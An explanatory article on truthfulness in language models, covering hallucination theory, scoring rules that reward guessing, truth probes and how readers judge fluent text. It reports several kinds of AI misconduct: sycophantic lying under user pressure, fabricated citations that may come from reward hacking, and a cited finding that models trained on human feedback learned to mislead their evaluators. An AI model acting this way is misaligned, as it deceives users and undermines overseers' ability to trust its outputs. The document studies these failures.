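# Truthfulness in language models: expressing uncertainty, showing sources, verifying claims and answering for errors

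## What it means for a language model to be truthful

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People use products built around these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look up facts, summarise documents and get advice. The replies read equally well whether they are right or wrong. A language model is truthful to the extent that its statements are true. Researchers and regulators use other words, such as honesty and accuracy, for related but different properties, and a system can have one of these properties while lacking another.

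### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, units of text that range from parts of words to whole phrases. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, gives a simple account of how it does this in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. Training assigns each token a set of coordinates, like longitude and latitude but with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. "Dog" and "cat" might share a position on a dimension for pets and differ on one for the noises animals make. Given the words "The dog barks at the", the model computes which tokens are likely to come next, such as "cat" and "postman", and a randomising step picks one. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

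The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers have the model predict each next token in billions of words of articles, manuals and online discussion, and adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The resulting model holds distributed patterns rather than a database, and it uses them to produce a plausible continuation of a prompt (the user's text), as Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy (2025) explain in *The Right to Be Remembered*. Often the continuation is also true, because "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" far more often than "Berlin" does. Where the training text is thin or contradictory, the same procedure still produces a fluent sentence. A plausible falsehood that a model presents as true is called a hallucination.

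Developers then train the model further on feedback, commonly by having people rate its replies and adjusting it towards the ones they prefer. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, warn that this rewards whatever the raters like. Replies can become more persuasive without becoming better grounded, and they can become sycophantic, agreeing with users to please them. Many products also add retrieval, in which software searches the web or a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds. The model then has better material to work from, but it still generates the reply token by token.

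### Truthfulness and its neighbours

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties by how a system's statements, its beliefs and the world relate to one another. For every statement S:

- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone is not enough, because an honest system can hold a false belief and state it. In practice truthfulness comes in degrees, and Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. They also note that a system that never stated anything would meet this definition, so a useful standard must also consider how much the system answers.

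None of these definitions includes fluency, meaning how well formed and readable a text is. Accuracy on a test is closer to truthfulness but still different. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another answers 60, gets them all right and declines the rest. The first model has higher accuracy, 80% against 60%, but it made 20 false statements and the second made none. A test score also depends on the answer key. Li and colleagues point out that accuracy usually means agreement with a fixed reference dataset, which is narrower than truth.

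A model's output is faithful if it agrees with a document that the user or a retrieval system has supplied. A summary is unfaithful if it contradicts the document or adds something the document does not contain, even when the addition is true. Li and colleagues count unfaithfulness as a type of hallucination, separate from factual error. Using "hallucination" only for plausible falsehoods makes it easier to tell the two apart.

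### Six cases

Suppose a user asks what year a village church opened. The model has no information about this and outputs 1874, which happens to be right. That statement is true, so the problem shows up only over many such questions. If each has fifty plausible years and the model picks one at random, about forty-nine answers in fifty will be false. Truthfulness therefore has to be a standard for whole systems as well as for single statements. The wording matters too, since "possibly 1874, but this is a guess" would have claimed no more than the model had grounds for.

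A model makes a sincere error when, for example, it repeats a wrong birth date for a minor composer because every source it can reach gives that date. The statement is false but honest, so far as that word applies. Evans and colleagues would hold it against the system only if it was negligent, meaning that an AI system could feasibly have recognised it as unacceptably likely to be false. Under one test they suggest, a claim is negligent if almost all similar systems would have given a more truthful answer or said "I don't know". They apply this to a sales system that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when the hats block only the UVB part.

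An answer can also be literally true and still mislead. For example, a shop's chatbot might tell a customer that nobody has ever returned a certain kettle, when the kettle only went on sale yesterday. This meets the standard Evans and colleagues call narrow truthfulness, which only rules out stating falsehoods. It doesn't meet their standard of broad truthfulness, which also rules out misleading people with true statements and requires openness about the limits of one's knowledge. They prefer to enforce the narrow standard because the broad one is too vague to apply consistently, and they rely on follow-up questions to cover much of the difference. The customer can ask whether a knowledgeable third party would find the conversation misleading, and a false "no" would breach the narrow standard. This mainly helps customers who already suspect something, so the broad standard remains the right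 aim even where nobody can enforce it.

A summary is faithful if it accurately reflects its source, even when the source is wrong. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report that dates the opening of a bridge to 1931, a year too early. A summary that repeats the date is faithful, while one that corrects it without comment is true but unfaithful. A model can be both truthful and faithful by writing "according to the report, the bridge opened in 1931", which is a true statement about the report. If the model omits the attribution, the date becomes its own claim and truthfulness applies. For Evans and colleagues, whether the falsehood is negligent depends on whether there was good reason to believe the source.

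Neither standard fits a short story written on request. For Fisher, a model's output can be judged true or false when it responds to a request for facts. Requests for facts and requests for fiction can look alike. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such event, but ChatGPT produced a detailed account that was set in the summer of 1992 and included photographers. The text would have been harmless as a comic sketch, but the prompt presupposed that the event had happened, and a reader would take the reply as history. A month later the same prompt produced a reply that no record of the incident existed, although other users could still get false accounts from similar prompts.

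Where experts disagree, there may be no agreed fact to grade an answer against, so the standard is whether the answer's confidence fits the state of the evidence. For example, Evans and colleagues suggest treating a flat statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment as negligent, but accepting a version that offers one reading of the evidence and mentions the disagreement. Giving a number is not enough, since "exactly 72% likely, all evidence considered" is also a very confident claim. The model can also report what surveys of economists have found, which anyone can check. Li and colleagues use the term "consensus illusion" for an answer that reflects one perspective but gives the impression that everyone agrees.

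### Can a model lie, or is it indifferent to truth?

A lie is usually defined as an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe. If models have no beliefs, they cannot lie. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) takes this position and argues that AI systems cannot make truthful claims either, because their architecture and data determine what they output.

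The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described another way of departing from the truth in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. Unlike the liar, who opposes the truth, the bullshitter ignores it, and what he says may even be true. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a passage in which Frankfurt writes that the one thing such a speaker always misrepresents is what he is up to.

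Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea of bullshit to ChatGPT in a 2024 paper. They argue that the model is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has something like intentions, these come from its design, and it was designed to produce text that resembles human writing, with truth as a by-product. They therefore call its output "soft bullshit". More tentatively, they also attribute "hard bullshit" to ChatGPT, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

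Fisher objects that a thing without intentions is no more a speaker than the wind is when it makes a "shhh" in the trees. Fisher instead proposes the term "mindless bullshitting" for responding to a request for facts with a claim that one hasn't assessed for truth or falsity. By this definition, whether a model is bullshitting depends on how the product works. A model that generates text without any check is bullshitting, but it stops once some procedure checks its output, even if the sources used are poor.

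Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, finds that earlier replies, including Fisher's, do not fully answer the argument on its own terms. In a shorter piece for Times Higher Education, *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) argues that a chatbot lacks the ulterior motive of Frankfurt's bullshitter. Routledge also compares a model to a compass, which helps people find north even though it responds only to a magnetic field. The comparison does not settle the matter, because Hicks and his co-authors had allowed that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. The disagreement depends on whether anything inside the model tracks truth and, if so, whether it affects the output.

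*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as a serious possibility that a system built to predict text tracks truth because doing so helps it predict. Researchers test this with probes. They feed a model statements that they have labelled true or false, record the activations (the numbers inside the network at a given layer) and fit a simple classifier that uses them to separate the two groups. If the classifier also works on new statements, the activations carry information about truth.

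*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested such probes on the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B, using definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. The probes were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Within each kind of statement they scored above 0.95, and a probe trained on one kind worked well on the others. The same probes barely beat chance on sycophantic lying, scoring about 0.55. To collect examples of such lying, the researchers asked the model science questions, asked again with an invented biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched. A probe trained on all the material together did well throughout, so a shared signal does exist.

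Findings like these have encouraged researchers to measure dishonesty directly:

- *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently to neutral prompts, and counts an answer under pressure as dishonest if it contradicts that belief.
- *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves "lying" for cases in which a model can answer correctly and gives false information because something in the situation rewards it.
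- *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a Bullshit Index, which is near 0 when a model's claims follow its internal beliefs and near 1 when they are largely independent of them.

On these definitions a model can lie, and indifference to truth becomes something to measure case by case.

Sceptics can reply that the internal signal is inconsistent. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 it sorted negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards, because it had picked up surface features of the sentences. This error disappeared only in the middle layers. Signals for arithmetic and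 for counting longer lists of cities emerged in later layers and generalised less well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for simple factual recall.

Ying and colleagues report a result that better supports the sceptics. When they pushed the model's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, its confidence in correct answers rose, but pushing along the general direction made performance slightly worse. The general signal may therefore be detectable from outside but play no part in the model's output, which is close to what Hicks and his co-authors mean by indifference.

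The evidence as a whole counts against the claim that nothing in a model responds to whether a statement is true, but it does not show that models have beliefs firm enough to base a rule on. The probing studies also used models smaller and older than the leading commercial ones.

### A standard that needs no theory of belief

Evans and colleagues propose judging a system's statements by whether they are true, regardless of what the system believes. They see several difficulties with enforcing honesty alone. A developer who wanted a system to be able to deceive might make it too opaque for anyone to identify its beliefs. A system with many parts could output a falsehood even if no part contradicted its own beliefs, just as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats what colleagues know to be false. Training that rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood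 may produce a system that believes the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion".

Since no system will be perfectly truthful, the rule they propose covers only negligent falsehoods. Evaluators would first decide whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false, and then whether AI systems at the time could have recognised that. The threshold could rise as systems improve. The rule would treat negligent falsehoods the same whether they were lies, bullshit or mistakes. Tests of honesty would still provide useful supporting evidence about a system.

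Someone has to decide what counts as true, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture these evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda. Even well-meaning evaluators could entrench current opinion. Evans and colleagues would therefore let a system put forward any view with suitable caveats, including that the Earth is flat, provided it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. They also want evaluators to treat many judgements as provisional and to avoid relying heavily on precedent. Evaluators should understand a topic at least as well as the system they judge, which looks harder to achieve now than in 2021, when Evans and colleagues could assume that human experts outperformed AI on almost all questions. Where that no longer holds, evaluators need help from AI systems, and someone must first establish that those systems are truthful.

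Even without public evaluators, the companies that make the models already decide much of what counts as truthful. Zhavoronkov and colleagues note that companies choose the training data, filter outputs, build human judgements into the model through feedback, and decide whether users see one synthesised answer or several perspectives. A public standard, whether a legal duty or an industry code, would at least give outsiders something to inspect and contest. Li and colleagues caution regulators against settling for higher accuracy scores, because a system that is right more often can lead its users to stop checking, and the remaining errors then do more harm.

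Someone reading a single answer usually cannot tell whether it meets any of these standards. Four requirements, covering uncertainty, sources, verification and accountability, are meant to help. First, the system should signal how likely a statement is to be wrong, and decline to answer when it has too little information. Second, it should be able to identify where a statement comes from, judge how good that source is, and show it to the reader. Third, a person or another program should check the claims in an answer against evidence before the reader sees it. Fourth, an identifiable person or organisation should have to explain an error, correct it and bear its consequences.

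## Why fluent text is not evidence of truth

A reader who cannot check an answer can still see how well it reads. That would be useful if true answers usually read better than false ones. Among human authors there was some reason to expect this, since clear and correct prose took education and effort. Language models produce such prose at almost no cost, on any subject. The case against relying on it has four premises:

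1. Fluency comes from patterns that recur in text.
2. Many facts follow no pattern.
3. The tests by which developers grade models reward guessing.
4. Readers take fluency as a sign of truth.

Much of the theory comes from three researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and one at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) set it out as a preprint, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised it for Nature and added an experiment. In November 2025 the researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong but read like correct ones.

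### Fluency comes from patterns that recur

Almost every sentence in a model's training text is an example of spelling, word order and punctuation, so the common rules of a language appear there millions of times. The same rules apply to sentences outside the training text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the preprint, notes that large pretrained models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open. It compares this with sorting photographs of cats and dogs, which a program can learn to do from millions of labelled examples. No program could learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph, however many examples it had.

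In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) use VC dimension to describe how grammar differs from facts such as birthdays. VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. If it is low, a moderate number of examples is enough to find a good rule that also works for new cases. Grammar has a fairly short description and a low VC dimension. Birthdays have a high one because any assignment of dates to people is possible, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help predict the next.

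A model trained on the sentence "She was born on 12 May 1931" can reuse the wording to state anyone's date of birth, but it can reuse the date only for her. When a user asks about someone whose birth date the model hasn't learned, it can write a perfect sentence with a date that is little better than random.

Some facts follow rules. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) calls these systematic and other facts arbitrary. Its example of a systematic fact is that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, which a model can get right without having read it. That *The Shining* came out in 1977 is an arbitrary fact, which a model has to have read. A model may be reliable on one kind of fact and not the other, with no change in how its sentences read.

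### Many facts have no pattern

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

Language models copy errors from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would generate false statements even if every training document were true. Their proof compares generating statements with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. The test for this simpler task is half true statements, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and half false ones, drawn evenly from all plausible falsehoods. Any language model can be used to classify the statements, because it assigns a probability to each one. A statement is labeled valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number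 of plausible false statements.

The result is a lower bound on how often the model states falsehoods:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- err_iiv is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong when used as a classifier.
- |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, and |E| the number that are false. For most facts |E| is far larger, so the fraction is small.
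- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total probability that those statements have in the training distribution.

The proof treats the classifier's two possible mistakes separately. If the classifier accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If the classifier rejects a valid statement, the model gives that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|. Doubling the share of the test made up of rejected valid statements gives the total probability that the training distribution places on statements at or below this threshold. The model places the same total on them, to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's total can be on valid statements, since there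 are at most |V| of them, so the rest must be on false ones.

For example, a model might pick one of 1,000 people at random, none of whose birthdays appear in the training text, and state a random birthday for that person. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 false ones. Each has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects them all. It is therefore wrong about every valid statement, which makes err_iiv one half. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7% to one decimal place.

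The bound must hold even for models that never state a falsehood. Horokh and Rizzo check it on a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. Its error rate is zero, but δ is close to 1, because the model puts all its probability on a sentence that makes up little of the training text. They also check a perfect copy of the training distribution, which makes no errors and is perfectly calibrated, but would take an impractical amount of data to build. Real pretrained models fall between these extremes, and their training pushes δ towards zero. If the statements above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a constant would improve the model's predictions, which is what training optimizes for.

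#### Counting facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues express the bound in terms of the singleton rate, which anyone with the training data could calculate. This is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by the number of training examples. It builds on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird is of a species not yet recorded is about 20%.

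In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays a model is likely to encounter next belong to people who don't appear in that text. The model can only guess those dates, and nearly every guess will be wrong, so a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. It may still correctly recall every birthday that appeared once, because the number of those birthdays is used only to estimate how many others are missing.

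The full statement holds with a probability of at least 99%, and it subtracts three terms from the singleton rate (sr):

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training examples. The first correction subtracts about half a percentage point. The second subtracts about 12 points when N is a million and about 1.5 when N is a hundred million. "At least about 20%" is therefore a fair reading only for very large collections of text.

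The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the proof. A training procedure cannot depend on an answer it has never seen, so the proof can treat the right answer as if it were drawn at random after training. The supplement also describes a calibrated procedure whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, which means the bound cannot be made much stronger. The procedure memorises every answer it sees, and on other questions it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise guesses. This suggests why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A calibrated model learns to say it as often as the text does, and still guesses the rest of the time.

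The singleton bound first appeared in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or abstention. Miao and Kearns tested that version in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which fits the bound, since hallucination can fall below the singleton rate only if the model is miscalibrated.

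They also fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made the model overconfident about the repeated facts and cut hallucination by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. The general relationship has good support, but when repetition helps depends on the model, and all of these models were tiny by current standards.

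Reducing the share of facts that appear only once in the training data may also lead a model to make fewer discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA sequences with given properties, and varied how many facts appeared only once. When more did, the models made more correct proposals that were absent from the training data. The 2023 theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In science some are much more plausible than others, and a model that goes beyond its training data will produce discoveries along with falsehoods. A statement without a source in the training text may therefore be true, but readers can't tell from its wording.

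### Errors that missing data does not explain

Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. Every capital appears in many documents, so the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear only once in the training data) is about zero, and so is the lower bound it sets on the error rate.

Invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, although by the same reasoning they should be rare. Authors want people to notice their work, so a title tends to appear on a personal web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other people's reference lists. The bound is consistent with these errors because it sets only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, meaning one badly suited to representing the facts. Unlike a database of titles, which returns a stored reference or nothing, a neural network can attach a real title to the wrong authors. They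 do not test this possible explanation.

The proof does cover poor models in general. If even the best classifier in a family of models must make many mistakes on the "is it valid?" test, every model in that family must also generate many errors. One example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model gives the same probabilities for the next word in each. One should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind", so the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

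Counting letters is a current example. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models process this word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. Better methods can remove this kind of error, but reasoning can't supply a birthday that is missing from the model's training data.

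### Do models have to hallucinate?

These bounds apply to pretrained models. Developers train the models behind ChatGPT and Claude further before release, and in doing so they can deliberately break the calibration on which the bounds depend. The preprint describes a system that could never hallucinate because it would look up a fixed list of questions in a database, pass sums to a calculator and answer "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI likewise concludes that language models need not hallucinate, because they can abstain. It adds that identifying its limits can be easier for a small model. A model with no ability in Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in that language, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

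*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that rewards can change only the style of a model's output, because the model must always compute a next token and has no internal mechanism for withholding output. A model does always produce tokens, but those tokens can spell out "I don't know", and models can learn to give that answer. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions in one of the tests described below. Whether a model abstains on the right questions is harder to establish and depends on how well something inside the model tracks what it knows.

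Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. They imagine a numbered list of all possible models and another of all possible questions. They define the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number outputs, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one question. They also use Alan Turing's proof that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop.

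Both arguments show that no model can answer every question correctly. They show that every model must state falsehoods only if models cannot abstain, and the version of the halting problem that Mohsin and colleagues use rules out abstention by allowing only the answers 0 and 1. They say that refusing to answer reveals incompleteness, which is a fair criticism of a model that claims to know everything, but an incomplete model can still be truthful.

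### Grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues point to benchmarks to explain why models that can abstain so often guess. Benchmarks are the standard tests developers use to compare models and choose which to release. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Since some answer has a probability above zero, guessing always has the higher expected score, however uncertain the model is. If a model guessed the answers to 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, it would gain about ten points and state about 3,640 false dates.

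Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors and a 3 or 4 to an unhelpful one, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a hallucination.

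Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

#### Penalties and the threshold for answering

The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so a model should answer only if p exceeds the threshold

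t = L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 1/2, a penalty of 3 gives 3/4 and a penalty of 9 gives 9/10. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so its threshold is zero. The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by awarding t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

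Many school exams have used such penalties, and so have earlier tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues propose two additions. The first is to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric, so a model can adjust how readily it guesses. The second is to apply such rules to the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test that few leaderboards include.

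In February 2026 they used SimpleQA to test whether each scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it returns the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know". The table gives the average score without and with the safeguard.

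| Model | Rule hidden, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule hidden, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

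Under ordinary scoring (first column of results), the safeguard lowers every model's score, so a developer who cared about the score would leave the safeguard out even though it reduces false statements. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raises all four models' scores whether or not the question includes the rule, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the rule has a separate benefit because models respond to it. Without the safeguard, GPT-5's score rises from 0.05 to 0.18 just from adding the rule to the question.

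The gains in the "rule stated, no penalty" column should be read with caution because the safeguard worked differently there. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore shows that a second attempt helps a little, but it is not evidence about abstention.

Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

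#### Does grading cause the guessing?

The proof shows what benchmarks reward, and the experiment shows that ordinary scoring makes a useful safeguard look harmful, but neither shows how far benchmark scores have shaped the models people use. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise for these scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues do not test it by training one model under each scoring rule and comparing the results.

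Invented references offer some further evidence. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) followed three openly available models from pretraining through the later stages of training and asked each version 900 questions about law, science and medicine. On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated chance that a reply contained a false citation rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% after the last stage. The rise is partly because pretrained models seldom cite anything.

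A second comparison avoids that problem by changing only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the rate of false citations in the further-trained models rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect.

Training that rewarded answers that look well sourced would explain this result. But a model that simply follows instructions would also produce more citations on request, including false ones. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, where the incentive to invent a reference is strongest, but it did not. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the cause. The wider claim about benchmarks also needs such an experiment to settle it.

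Real users rarely say how serious an error would be, a practical difficulty that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge and that even a perfect benchmark would not remove. Horokh and Rizzo point out that a wrong birthday may not matter at all, or may matter a great deal if a hospital uses it to confirm a patient's treatment. The question could be worded the same way in both cases. Open rubrics test whether a model can adjust its caution to stated penalties, but not whether it can infer the stakes when they are unstated, as it must in ordinary use.

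### Readers take fluency as a sign of truth

Psychologists have long found that how a statement reads affects whether people believe it. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily readable statements true more often. The colour had no bearing on the facts, so ease of reading itself must have affected belief. The experiment tested only the look of single sentences, though, and well-written prose may work differently.

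In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied longer texts of the kind a chatbot might produce, using summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some summaries were accurate and some were invented. The invented ones matched the accurate ones in length, tone and scholarly style, and one credited silk production to a fictional "Hua Dynasty". The 81 participants were fluent in English and were not experts on the topics. Each read one summary as plain text, one under a "Made with AI" banner and one beside a panel showing how many of its claims had been verified, which the researchers call provenance density. Participants rated each summary from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

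| What readers saw | Invented text | Accurate text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Provenance panel | 3.93 | 8.08 |

Readers shown plain text rated the invented summaries slightly higher than the accurate ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Their comments suggest that they relied on the quality of the writing. One participant judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed", and another found the summaries believable and well written.

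The design weakens this result. Not every combination of topic and display appeared. In plain form, the only accurate text was about quantum computing, while the invented texts were about silk and matcha. If people find quantum computing harder to believe, that could have hidden a real ability to spot inventions. The study also did not vary fluency, since every text was well written. It is good evidence that non-experts can mistake polished falsehoods for truth, but weaker evidence that the polish is the reason. Reber and Schwarz varied ease of reading while keeping the facts the same, so each experiment partly compensates for the other's limitations.

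Zhang and colleagues set the provenance panel by hand, so that it always showed strong support for accurate texts and none for invented ones. The large gap in ratings, between 3.93 and 8.08, therefore shows what readers could do with a perfect signal. The researchers also built an automatic version, but on 200 model answers it separated hallucinations from other answers only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.535 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who trusted the panel would be misled whenever it was wrong.

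The people whose ratings developers use in training can make the same mistake. To see what a rater who never checks citations would favour, Naboulsi trained a scoring program on surface features of citations, with no information on whether the cited works exist. It scored the output of the further-trained models higher 86% of the time, mainly because those models cited more. Naboulsi also cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, who found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had trained them to.

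## How a model's confidence is measured, and when it should decline to answer

A model that never declines will state a falsehood whenever it doesn't know the answer, but declining at random withholds right answers at the same rate as wrong ones. To choose which questions to decline, a system needs a confidence score, a number that tends to be higher when the answer is right. It can then answer only when the score is above a threshold, which depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

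### Five ways to obtain a confidence score

Suppose a user asks a model which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. The model replies "Channel 12", and someone wants to know how far to trust that answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this question to illustrate the rare facts that test the limits of a model's knowledge.

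The most direct way to measure a model's confidence in a reply is to multiply the probabilities it gave to the reply's tokens. A reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Long replies get low products, so researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. This method scores the wording of a reply rather than the fact it states. "Channel 12", "Channel Twelve" and "It was Channel 12" divide the probability between them, so each can look doubtful even if the model gives that station a high probability overall.

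Kadavath and colleagues used another method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They showed the model a question and its proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability of the token "True". Differences in wording matter less here because there are only two possible replies. However, a model that has learned a wrong fact will probably also judge it to be true.

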